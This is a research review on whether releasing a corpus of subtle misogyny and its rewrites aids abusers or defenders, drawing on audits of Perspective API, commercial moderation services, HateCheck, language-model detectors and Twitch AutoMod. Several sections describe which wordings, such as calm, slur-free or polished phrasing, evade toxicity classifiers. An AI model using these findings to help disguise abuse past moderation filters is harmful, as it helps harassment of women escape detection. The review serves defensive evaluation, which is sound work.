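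### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine the same comparison in more detail. They compare how much a publication helps people who would misuse it (attackers) with how much it helps people trying to prevent the misuse (defenders), and deliberately leave out other benefits such as scientific progress. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often leads to a quick fix. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this would hold for AI research.

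Attackers would know a lot about subtle misogyny even without a released corpus. People already know how to be condescending, and those who find wording that evades a classifier can share it.

However, Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common version of this argument, which excuses a publication because similar work already exists or another group will soon publish it. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, the earlier release of ParaDetox does not justify releasing Biasly, even though it lowers Biasly's added risk in the calculation above. Added risk is the better guide to what one release will do, but if every team relied on it, each could use the others' releases to justify its own.

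The next factor is whether attackers can absorb and apply the work. The actors who gain most can use the knowledge but could not produce it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." This zone looks narrow for Biasly's pairs. Training a rewriting model takes some technical skill, and a person with that skill could probably assemble examples without Biasly. A person without it can read the passages but will learn little that they could not have picked up from films.

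The risk also depends on the form of the release. A finished rewriting tool would help less skilled attackers more than a data file would. Publishing the labels without the rewrites would provide the data needed for detection while withholding the pairs of original and rewritten texts.

A list of passages that a classifier misses is useful both to people improving the classifier and to people trying to evade it. This is a real concern for Biasly.

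Shevlane and Dafoe again begin with what defenders would have without the publication. Moderation companies already know that filters miss subtle abuse, but labelled examples of it are harder to get. The Biasly team paid its annotators 25 Canadian dollars an hour, which a large platform could afford but a small forum probably couldn't. Defenders also need people to work on the problem and the skill to use the data, and a small forum would depend on someone else to build the detector.

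Defences against this kind of evasion may be limited. A classifier that relies on rude words needs retraining, which is slower than patching a line of code, and even a retrained model cannot settle cases on which experts disagree. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a further difficulty from research on Grover, a model that generates fake news articles. When a detector filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. The same could plausibly happen with disguised misogyny, so a fixed corpus would become somewhat less useful for defence as people changed how they wrote.

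Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with master-key locks, for which a researcher published a serious weakness in 2003. Fixing it meant replacing locks building by building. A defence is easier to distribute for a classifier, because a moderation service can update the classifier centrally for every site that uses it. Sites still have to accept the cost and the extra false positives.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, largely because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Biasly is a partial exception because the immediate target is a classifier, which developers can retrain. On balance, the factors seem to favour defenders slightly, mostly because attackers have so little to learn from the corpus. Defenders lose that advantage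 if nobody uses the data to build a working detector.

### What general-purpose language models change

Language models that paraphrase on request have probably helped people without the corpus evade classifiers more often. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions, three times each. It directly refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. The model softened the language even though the instructions did not mention tone. On a four-level scale from formal to taboo, linguists placed the paraphrases of derogatory sentences an average of 0.87 levels closer to formal than the originals, and those of taboo sentences 1.7 levels closer.

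This shows that a model will make a text less rude by default, but not that the prejudice survives. One of the paper's examples is a label-changing rewrite, in which the model replaced a homophobic slur with "individual" and left an ordinary question about health.

In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 reword 1,000 openly hateful tweets in an implicit style. After human review, they retained the 375 that kept the original meaning, so even a capable model often failed to produce a usable version. On those 375, two older hate-speech detectors had macro-F1 scores of only 0.55 and 0.56. A detector that Zhao and colleagues designed to separate hateful intent from style reached 0.76, although it had trained only on explicit hate. They didn't need a parallel corpus of misogyny for either the rewording or the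 improved detection.

Language models can make parallel corpora too. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) reports that they rewrite hate speech about as well as human annotators do. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) contains 16,000 machine-made pairs in German, Spanish, French and Russian, more than five times as many as Biasly has. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors tend to be less effective on text from newer language models, and *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) lists subtle and paraphrased hate among detectors' frequent failures.

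Language models also make a released corpus less valuable to defenders, who can use them to generate training data too. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used eight language models to produce 791,000 labelled texts. Further training on a subset raised one detector's average F1 score from 70.7% to 78.4%. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) improved detection of implicit hate by 12.9 points by relabelling existing data and using language models to add to it.

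Language models can replace Biasly's rewrites more easily than its expert judgements. Defenders need those judgements to decide what counts as misogyny, while someone trying to insult women already knows what they want to say. Language models therefore probably reduce the corpus's added risk more than its benefit, though nobody has measured either effect.

The added risk of a release looks smaller or larger depending on the baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers it minimal when a release only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns against always comparing a new system with the available systems that enable the most risk. Each release can then look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*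 (2026) describes as a "boiling frog" dynamic. A team that compared its misogyny corpus with current chatbots could justify almost any release, even as disguised abuse became steadily easier to produce. Withholding Biasly would do little to prevent this, however, because language models would cause most of the increase in risk.

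## Controlled tests of small wording changes

The simplest way to find out how much a classifier depends on wording is to change a few words in a text and compare the classifier's outputs before and after. This tests for evasion only if the changed text is still harmful, and most experiments so far either removed the harm or didn't check whether it remained.

### Edits that remove the sexism

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, started with questionnaires that psychologists published between 1936 and 2015 to measure sexist attitudes. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "Men are better leaders than women." The team collected 941 statements, then dropped 72 duplicates and 105 that were too sexual or too specific to one country, culture or sex. That left 764 statements, of which 536 were sexist and 228 were not.

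Five crowdworkers labelled each statement, and the majority agreed with the questionnaires on 743 of them. The other 21 mostly expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men, so people also had some trouble with sexism that sounds kind.

The team used the questionnaires to write a guide for labelling tweets. The guide separates a tweet's content (for example, a stereotype or a rule about how women should behave) from its phrasing. Either can make the tweet sexist, so a politely worded stereotype counts, as does a gendered insult that expresses no opinion about women in general.

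Crowdworkers used the guide to label three older Twitter collections and a new one, which the team gathered by searching for the phrase "call me sexist, but". Human readers evidently react to surface cues too, since annotators in a pilot were more likely to label a tweet sexist if it began with those words. The team therefore removed the phrase before the main labelling.

Crowdworkers then made label-changing rewrites of the sexist texts, editing as little as possible to make them harmless but still coherent. For example, they could remove "not" from "women are usually not as smart as men", or replace "smart" with "tall". Other crowdworkers checked the results, and the team discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist. By comparison, at least 17% of Biasly's rewrites kept some misogyny, although Biasly's annotators used a finer scale that included faint traces.

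| Source | Texts labelled | Sexist | Sexist texts with an edit | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tweets, benevolent sexism | 678 | 183 | 183 | 396 |
| Older tweets, hostile sexism | 678 | 278 | 275 | 567 |
| Older tweets, neither | 678 | 8 | 8 | 21 |
| "Call me sexist" tweets | 1,280 | 773 | 765 | 1,134 |
| Questionnaire statements | 764 | 536 | 72 | 129 |
| Total | 4,078 | 1,778 | 1,303 | 2,247 |

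Pairing each edit with its original gives 2,247 pairs. The table also shows that the older labels were unreliable. Earlier researchers had put all the tweets in the first two rows into collections of sexist tweets, but the crowdworkers found sexism in only a third of them.

Samory and colleagues trained three types of model, including logistic regression and BERT, and tested them on sets that were half sexist and half harmless texts. They then replaced all the harmless texts in each test set with edits. The logistic regression model trained on the older tweets had a macro-F1 of about 0.90 on the ordinary test set and less than 0.70 on the edited one.

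The sexist half of the test stayed the same, so the model's recall could not change, and the whole drop in macro-F1 came from false positives. If the model originally misclassified 10% of each half, it would have to flag about 48% of the harmless edits for its macro-F1 to fall to 0.70. This is a serious failure, but it is the opposite of evasion, because flagging "women are usually as smart as men" blocks a harmless comment.

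The ordinary test was easy partly because of how researchers had collected the tweets. A rule that flagged every text containing a gendered word reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 on the older collections with their original labels. The word "kat", the name of a television host, was one of the logistic regression model's strongest signs that a tweet was not sexist. Many of the tweets abused her personally without being sexist.

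Perspective API did worse than the gendered-word rule on every Twitter collection, even though the team had tuned Perspective's threshold on the training data. Sexist tweets in the benevolent collection scored higher than the harmless tweets there, but lower than the harmless tweets in the hostile collection. Perspective's scores mostly reflected how aggressive a tweet sounded, so they could help identify sexist insults but were much less useful for sexist opinions expressed in a neutral or pleasant tone.

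The team also trained models on the edits, swapping them for half of the harmless training texts and keeping the training set the same size. The resulting models did about as well as before, or better, on edited tests, and slightly better on ordinary ones. They also recognised more of the original sexist texts, with recall rising by 1% to 10% depending on the dataset. This is the experiment's only result on false negatives, and it suggests that label-changing pairs can reduce them slightly.

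Some of the improvement may come from the model learning the crowdworkers' editing habits. After training on edits, the logistic regression model's strongest signs of a harmless text were "people", "kid" and "person". Samory and colleagues see this as a welcome shift towards gender-neutral language. But the same words could become strong signs if crowdworkers often replaced "women" with "people" and the model simply learned to spot the replacement.

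The questionnaire statements were difficult for every model. Among models trained on other sources, the best was a BERT model whose training data included edits. It had an F1 score of 0.63 on the statements, compared with 0.60 for a BERT model trained without edits. Models trained on the statements themselves reached only 0.72. The statements are calm, grammatical and free of slurs, so they are probably a better guide to subtle misogyny than the tweets.

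### HateCheck and sentences about women

An overall score does not show which kinds of wording a classifier gets wrong, so *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests abilities one at a time. Its 29 small tests are based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen contain different expressions of hate, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. At least four of five annotators agreed with the label of each of the 3,728 sentences.

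The suite includes rewrites that remove the harm, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants", and rewrites that keep it, such as misspelling a hateful sentence.

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models trained on different sets of tweets, Perspective's score for identity-based attacks with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, another commercial filter. The first two columns below give accuracy on sentences that are identical except for the group they name. The other two give recall on hateful sentences about all seven groups.

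| Classifier | Women | Other six groups | Openly expressed hatred | Implied insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First BERT model | 34.9% | 69.1% to 73.9% | 88.6% | 71.4% |
| Second BERT model | 52.3% | 37.1% to 74.3% | 90.7% | 61.4% |
| Perspective | 80.5% | 79.6% to 80.8% | 98.6% | 85.0% |
| SiftNinja | 23.0% | 23.0% to 27.6% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The accuracy scores for women combine false positives and false negatives, but the sentence counts make it possible to partly separate them. Each group has 421 sentences, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. A filter that flagged nothing would get 22.8% right, so SiftNinja's 23.0% is barely better than flagging nothing. The first BERT model got 147 of the sentences about women right. Even if all 147 were hateful, it missed at least 178 of the 325 hateful sentences, or about 55%.

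Perspective treated the seven groups almost equally, and its recall fell only from 98.6% for openly expressed hatred to 85.0% for implied insults. These results don't show that it could detect subtle misogyny. The implied insults are still crude (one says that a group belongs in a zoo), and the suite has no stereotypes specific to women because the same sentence has to work for every group. Röttger and colleagues suggest testing "misogynistic tropes" in future work.

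Perspective's worst results were on harmless sentences. It correctly classified only 3.8% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 15.6% of those that quote hate speech to condemn it. On misspelled hateful sentences, its recall ranged from 68.2% to 88.7% depending on the type of misspelling. Both results are consistent with a classifier that reacts strongly to particular words, though in these tests that reduced accuracy on harmless sentences much more than recall on hateful ones.

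Those results are now six years old. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four current language models from Chinese developers. They measured the gap for women and also counted how often a model's answer changed when only the group named in a hateful sentence was changed. The answer changed for 0.9% of sentence templates with MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the lowest share, and 10.5% with Hy4 Preview, the highest. Because the sentence stays hateful after the swap, a changed answer reveals unequal treatment. The swap does not disguise misogyny, because the new sentence is no longer about women.

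Wang and Song also looked at HateCheck's meaning-preserving pairs, which link plain sentences to misspelled ones. They measured whether a model tended to get both versions right or both wrong, using a correlation that is 1 if this always happens and 0 if the errors are unrelated. The correlation was 0.55 for Hy4, which often missed the plain version of a hateful sentence when it missed the misspelled one. These shared misses are false negatives but not evasion, because the model missed the sentence even without the misspelling.

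### Explicit and implicit misogyny in real tweets

*Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (Strathern and Pfeffer, 2022) compared existing tweets without rewriting them. It used the 5,000 most retweeted of about 267,000 tweets that mentioned the actress Amber Heard's account between 2019 and 2021, after she had accused Johnny Depp of domestic violence. Two annotators sorted the tweets into eleven overlapping classes. Explicit misogyny made up 35.6% of the tweets and implicit misogyny 30.3%. The rest were supportive tweets, neutral tweets and advertising.

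Perspective's average toxicity score was 0.572 for the explicit tweets and 0.493 for the implicit ones. The distribution of explicit scores peaked above 0.7, the threshold Google recommended, according to Strathern and Pfeffer. The implicit scores were spread almost evenly, with more very low values than very high ones. A perfectly even spread would put 30% of the implicit tweets above 0.7, so the true share was probably somewhat lower. Strathern and Pfeffer conclude that Perspective detects explicit misogyny to some extent but fails to detect implicit misogyny. One calm tweet that sarcastically thanked Heard scored only 0.28.

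The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than a controlled test because the two groups of tweets differ in topic and length as well as directness. The gap between the averages is also only 0.079. The implicit category is broad. It includes doubting Heard's account and supporting Depp, which many readers would not consider misogynistic in themselves, so some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about what misogyny is. Sarcastic tweets had the lowest average of any misogyny class, at 0.356, but tweets that speculated about Heard's credibility averaged 0.572, the same as the explicit group.

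### Changing "you" to "they"

More recent experiments reword the same text, which avoids the problem of comparing different texts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, examined 1.25 million news-site comments that crowdworkers had already rated for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, flagged 12.1% of the harmless comments that did not contain "you" or a related word and 50.9% of those that contained four or more. Individual human raters flagged 5.9% and 10.0% respectively, a far smaller difference.

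Comments that say "you" a lot might simply be ruder, so Yue and Vance reworded them in two ways. First, a fixed rule replaced "you" with "they" and changed nothing else. Second, another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote two paraphrases of each comment with the same meaning, tone and politeness, one addressing the person as "you" and the other referring to them in the third person. The sample consisted of 3,000 clearly harmless comments, half of them replies to other replies, and 1,000 toxic comments. The table shows the share that each model flagged with "you" and then without it.

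| Comments and type of change | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies, fixed rule | 28.4% → 19.5% | 33.6% → 21.9% |
| Harmless replies, paraphrases | 26.7% → 18.1% | 34.4% → 22.2% |
| Toxic comments, fixed rule | 74.0% → 65.1% | 78.8% → 70.2% |
| Toxic comments, paraphrases | 70.2% → 60.2% | 76.4% → 67.8% |

Yue and Vance also tested the reverse change, replacing "they" with "you" in harmless replies. Haiku's flag rate rose from 9.8% to 14.6% and Sonnet's from 13.8% to 20.1%, so the pronoun itself affects the answer. For instance, Haiku classified a comment as toxic when it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but not when the pronoun was "they".

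A single cue like this can distort research as well as moderation. Replies deep in a discussion contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels suggested that discussions grew more toxic as they went on, although human ratings fell slightly. Replacing the pronouns removed about two thirds of this false trend, while telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made it worse.

Most of these errors are false positives, because the harmless comments were harmless in both versions. The toxic comments come closer to a test of evasion, since their flag rates fell by 8.6 to 10 points even though the insults were still there. However, the human ratings apply only to the original comments, and an insult about someone may seem less toxic than the same insult said to them directly, so part of the drop could be reasonable.

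None of this was about misogyny, and the bias could help or hinder the detection of subtle misogyny. "You explained that well, for a woman" contains "you", so a language model with this bias might be more likely to flag it, though for the wrong reason. The bias would not make the model more likely to flag a general claim about what women are good at.

### Paraphrasing and polishing

Language models often change more than a pronoun when they reword a text. In a study by Ferrara and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases were milder than the originals on average. The team started with 599 slurs and other sensitive expressions from specialised dictionaries, including misogynistic terms. Ten linguists rated a sample of original and paraphrased sentences without knowing which was which.

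After paraphrasing, 37.9% of the derogatory sentences were still derogatory, and 58.9% had become informal or formal. Of the sentences in the most offensive class, taboo, 15.6% stayed taboo and 51.6% became informal. Of the formal sentences, 87.1% stayed formal.

These figures measure only tone, and a courteous sentence that belittles women could easily count as polite. Checking whether the reworded sentences were still prejudiced would require a separate rating for prejudice.

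Ferrara and colleagues also had six small open models classify the sentences, with accuracy ranging from 35% to 52%. Simpler classifiers that only counted words, trained on some of the linguists' ratings, reached between 40% and 55%. Several of the language models tended to put a paraphrase in the same class as its original even where the linguists saw a change. Neither kind of classifier would be a good substitute for human judges in a test of evasion.

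Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, studied writing assistants that polish a message before the user sends it. They had four open models polish comments that people had already rated for toxicity, then scored both versions with a classifier. Their main measure was

Retention = (correlation of scores for polished texts with human ratings) / (correlation of scores for originals with human ratings)

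Both correlations compare rankings, so 100% retention means the classifier ranks the polished comments by toxicity as well as it ranked the originals. Retention was 42% when Llama 3.1 polished the comments, changing 36% of the words on average. It was at least 94% with Qwen3-14B, which changed only 10%.

As a control, Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back. This changed 21% of the words without any attempt to improve the messages, and retention stayed at 89% or higher, so rewording alone doesn't explain the loss. Llama removed the profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any, and it deleted repeated punctuation about as often.

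In a simulation where half of the writers polished their messages with an assistant, a toxicity ranking found 73% of the most hostile writers who had not used the assistant but only 6% of those who had. The human ratings were again of the original messages, so the low figure may not mean that the classifier missed hostile text. In one of the paper's examples, polishing turned an insulting remark about a drunk into a neutral prediction of another incident, which a classifier would be right to give a low score. Training the classifier on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost signal, partly because comments that had differed in hostility became nearly identical. This suggests that polishing often removes the hostility from the text, although it may leave some subtle prejudice behind.

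### What a direct test would need

The experiments show that surface cues influence classifiers, including newer ones. Samory and colleagues' models flagged harmless edits that kept the vocabulary of sexism, Perspective misclassified negated hate, and changing a pronoun affected the judgments of two current Claude models. Some rewrites that preserve a misogynistic meaning would therefore go undetected, but the experiments don't establish how many. After Yue and Vance's pronoun swap, the best-controlled change, the models stopped flagging only about one toxic comment in ten and still flagged most of them.

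A direct test would start with misogynistic texts that a classifier flags. After rewording them, the researchers would ask readers who had not seen the originals to rate both versions, and keep only the pairs in which the misogyny was equally strong. The result would be

Evasion rate = (kept pairs whose rewrite is not flagged) / (all kept pairs)

Back-translation would make a good control, because some texts just above the threshold would drop below it after any rewording.

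None of these experiments measured this rate for subtle misogyny. HateCheck's misspelled sentences about women do preserve the meaning, but they are openly hostile.

Having people check that the rewrites are still misogynistic is expensive, but without this check the test could be badly wrong. If a rewrite had lost its misogyny, a classifier that correctly didn't flag it would appear to have made an error.

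## Audits of moderation services and tests of language models

Many websites rent a toxicity classifier from a technology company instead of building their own. The companies disclose little about how these services work, so researchers audit them by sending in texts and recording the scores. An audit measures the product a site would use, including its settings and any undisclosed updates, unlike laboratory tests on models that researchers trained themselves.

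### Five commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to Perspective API and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They took texts from four existing datasets and balanced each one so that half the texts were hateful. The services score different categories of abuse, such as insults or threats, so the team used the highest score from the categories that best fitted each dataset. A site that checks only one category might miss more hateful texts than the services did in this test.

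Two of the datasets, ToxiGen and SBIC, focus on implicit hate. ToxiGen consists largely of sentences that a language model wrote, and SBIC contains real posts. The table compares them with Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments in which the abuse is more explicit. "Missed" is the share of hateful texts that a service did not flag, and "wrongly flagged" is the share of harmless texts that it flagged.

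| Service | ToxiGen, missed | ToxiGen, wrongly flagged | SBIC, missed | SBIC, wrongly flagged | Civil Comments, missed | Civil Comments, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 25.1% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 50.3% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% (probably about 54%) | 5.6% | 53.4% | 9.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
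| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 55.0% | 21.8% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

OpenAI's 33.2% looks like a misprint. On a balanced dataset,

accuracy = 1 − (false-negative rate + false-positive rate) / 2

so rates of 33.2% and 5.6% would give an accuracy of 80.6%. The paper reports 70.3%, which implies that OpenAI's service missed about 54% of the hateful sentences. An earlier and smaller version of the audit, by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, gives a miss rate of 56.0% and lists 33.2% as the false-positive rate.

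With that correction, four of the five services missed more than half of ToxiGen's hateful sentences. Google's service missed fewer but flagged 39% of the harmless sentences. All five missed a larger share of the hateful texts in both implicit datasets than in Civil Comments. Some of that gap may have other causes, since the texts in Civil Comments are longer and Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, published the dataset.

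Perspective's 75.4% is partly due to the threshold for flagging. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, meaning a randomly chosen hateful sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Its scores therefore captured much of the difference between the two, but most hateful sentences still scored too low to be flagged.

The datasets' labels are also disputable. Two of the researchers read 1,086 of the missed texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain, the fourth dataset. Depending on the service, they judged 7% to 12% not hateful and were unsure about another 12% to 18%, so the true miss rates may be somewhat lower. The misses aren't evidence of evasion, because the team did not take flagged texts and reword them.

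The results describe the services as they were in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues compared the services' accuracy in March and April and again in June and July, and found consistent results. According to the paper's appendix, OpenAI's version was text-moderation-001, dated March 2023, and Google's used the language model PaLM 2, dated August 2023. (A table in the main text appears to swap the two.) Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not say which model versions they were running.

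### Group names and positive words

To find out what the services react to, Hartmann and colleagues swapped the name of a marginalised group for that of a dominant one and left the rest of the sentence alone. They made 25,738 pairs from short templates and 9,190 from HateXplain, and calculated

difference = (score with the dominant group) − (score with the marginalised group)

A negative difference means the marginalised group's name raised the score. For example, "Being Jewish is fun" averaged 0.40 across the services and "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36, a difference of −0.04. The largest effects were for LGBTQIA+ terms, with an average difference of −0.24 for "gay". Words for women had only a small effect.

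A separate experiment used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong answer. SHAP hides words in different combinations and records how the score changes. For example, an invented service might score "You explained that well, for a woman" at 0.22. It might give 0.20 with both "well" and "woman" hidden, 0.35 with only "well" hidden, and 0.10 with only "woman" hidden. Revealing "woman" adds 0.15 when "well" is hidden and 0.12 when "well" is visible, so "woman" contributes the average, 0.135. By the same reasoning, "well" contributes −0.115. The two contributions add up to 0.02, the total change from 0.20 to 0.22.

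Group names were often among the words that most raised the scores of harmless texts that the real services flagged. Ordinary positive words often lowered the scores of hateful texts that the services missed. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely too heavily on group names, so they flag harmless mentions of a group and have difficulty detecting hate that doesn't name one.

Subtle misogyny may fit this pattern poorly. It often mentions women, as in the running example, but the mention adds little to the score, and any praise in the remark may lower it. *Watching the Watchers* reports that bias concerning women seems to have been "mostly rectified". This helps people who write harmlessly about women, but it doesn't show that the services recognise misogyny.

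### Accuracy on texts about women

For women as a target group, Hartmann and colleagues report AUC instead of false-negative and false-positive rates. They calculated it on sets made up half of texts about women and half of texts sampled at random from the whole dataset.

| Service | ToxiGen | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86% | 86% | 95% |
| Google | 76% | 68% | 61% |
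| Microsoft | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| OpenAI | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| Perspective | 90% | 89% | 94% |

Hartmann and colleagues report that moderation was most consistently accurate for women. OpenAI's service is an exception, as it scored 82% for women on ToxiGen, its lowest result for any of the eight groups.

These figures are weak evidence about subtle misogyny. A service can have a high AUC and still miss most of the hateful texts, as Perspective did on ToxiGen overall. ToxiGen is the only one of the three datasets that focuses on implicit hate, and its sample about women had just 202 sentences, half of them hateful. It is still largely unknown whether the services would flag a condescending remark by a real person.

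### Perspective's retraining and closure

Jigsaw is closing Perspective API, so sites that use it will soon need a replacement. In its closure notice, Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It is not offering direct help moving to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

Researchers depended on it too. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by how they used the service:

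| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective as a detector | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, Perspective was the measuring instrument or the filter, so any error in its scores carried over into the results.

Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without publishing version numbers or a change log. The review cites a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 had changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a published ranking.

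Retraining a classifier makes old evasion results hard to interpret. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and a misogynistic comment scores 0.83 while a rewrite with the same meaning scores 0.76 and so evades the classifier. If the retrained version scores them 0.74 and 0.68, it misses both, so the rewrite no longer counts as an evasion even though the classifier has got worse. A researcher who scored the original before the update and the rewrite after it could also mistake the effect of retraining for the effect of rewording.

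Perspective's low averages on Biasly can probably still be used to compare the originals with the rewrites, if the team scored both with the same version. But nobody can tell which version of the model produced those averages, and nobody will be able to repeat the measurement after the closure. The most useful missing figure is the share of Biasly's misogynistic passages that score above a threshold such as 80, which will then be impossible to calculate unless somebody has saved the scores. Researchers who already have access could still collect the scores before 31 December, but Jigsaw accepted new requests for access only until February.

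Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected and saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive does not include Biasly, but it does include HateCheck and EDOS, a sexism dataset of 20,000 texts, so researchers can still compare new detectors with Perspective on those two.

The closure also makes any rewrite tuned to Perspective less useful, although its replacements may have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. The name of OpenAI's current moderation service always points to the latest model, so results can again change without notice.

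### Language models as detectors

General-purpose language models could plausibly do better because they can use background knowledge that word-based classifiers lack. The best direct evidence on subtle misogyny is still the experiment by Crescenzi and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 classified 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and 2,344 English messages. Showing the model the news headline above an Italian comment raised recall by 12 percentage points when the instructions were in English but by less than 3 when they were in Italian, so the benefit of context depended on the language of the prompt.

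They then had a program look up background material for each text in Wikipedia, a slang dictionary or two feminist books. For the Italian comments, recall rose from 89.1% with the headline alone to 91.6% with slang definitions and 92.3% with passages from the books. For the English messages it fell:

| Background material | Recall on English messages |
|---|---|
| None | 96.6% |
| Wikipedia | 96.2% |
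| Slang dictionary | 80.6% |
| Feminist books | 72.3% |

The fall with the books is strange. The program found a relevant passage for only 40.8% of the English messages. If the other messages were unaffected, Llama must have changed its answer from misogynistic to harmless on about 60% of the messages that came with a passage. Crescenzi and colleagues suggest that the English messages need less background knowledge, which would explain why the books didn't help but not why they made the results so much worse.

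Neither collection contains harmless texts, so the gain from the feminist books could mean that Llama got better at recognizing misogyny, or only that the books made it more likely to label any text misogynistic. Testing it on harmless comments posted under the same headlines would distinguish between these explanations.

Llama's explanations give some reason for doubt. Two experts rated them from 0 to 2 for how well they identified the misogynistic assumption and stuck to the evidence. On a sample of 100 Italian comments, the explanations written without background material averaged only 0.59. Llama often flagged a comment but failed to explain what was wrong with it. The experts preferred the explanations that used background material, even in English, where the same material had lowered recall.

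The GitHub study, *Beyond Binary Moderation*, did include harmless texts. It tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 neutral comments and 440 harmful ones, with 40 in each of eleven categories. GPT-4o flagged 337 of the harmful comments and six of the neutral ones, for a recall of 76.6% and a precision of 98.3%. The category closest to the running example was "Discredit", which covers disrespectful criticism of someone's skills. GPT-4o labeled 21 of the 40 comments in that category neutral.

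Even these results may overstate how well the models perform. The researchers revised their instructions through 20 versions while testing them on the same comments, and they found 146 of the harmful comments by searching for keywords, which favours explicit wording. Some categories, such as threats of violence, also include abuse unrelated to gender.

False positives matter more in real use than in a test set, because most real comments are harmless. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied harmless comments that language models had flagged as toxic. Roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive words. The researchers took short comments without offensive words that three other models had wrongly flagged, and asked each model who had probably written them and in what situation. All three models mentioned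 women more often than men in their answers. These answers may not reflect how the models reached their decisions, but they raise the possibility that a model flags an innocent remark because it wrongly infers a sexist context.

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, still reached high recall on hate speech only with very low precision in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). The study tested it on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, which trained native speakers had labeled. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, even a model as accurate as GPT-4o was on GitHub comments would have a precision of about 27%, because its few mistakes on harmless texts would outnumber its correct flags. The study did not report separate results for subtle sexism, which is probably harder to detect than hate speech as a whole.

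Language models recognise much more implicit misogyny than the older classifiers did, but they still miss some, and the GitHub study found the most misses where the sexism was least explicit. The studies with the highest recall did not measure false positives.

### Platforms' own systems

Large platforms mostly run classifiers that outsiders cannot query. Twitch, a live-streaming site, is a partial exception because streamers can switch on its AutoMod filter for their own chat. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets to private streams with the filter at its strictest setting.

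AutoMod's misogyny filter caught 19.0% of the hateful comments about women. It caught 27.3% of those from SBIC but only 3.9% of those from ToxiGen. AutoMod seems to rely mainly on offensive words. Across all types of hate, about 90% of the comments it missed contained no profanity. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 missed comments, AutoMod blocked all of them. Language models that were given Twitch's guidelines as instructions did better on the same task.

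A person who wanted to post subtle misogyny on Twitch would have had little use for a corpus like Biasly to get past AutoMod, because most of the hateful comments about women got through unaltered.

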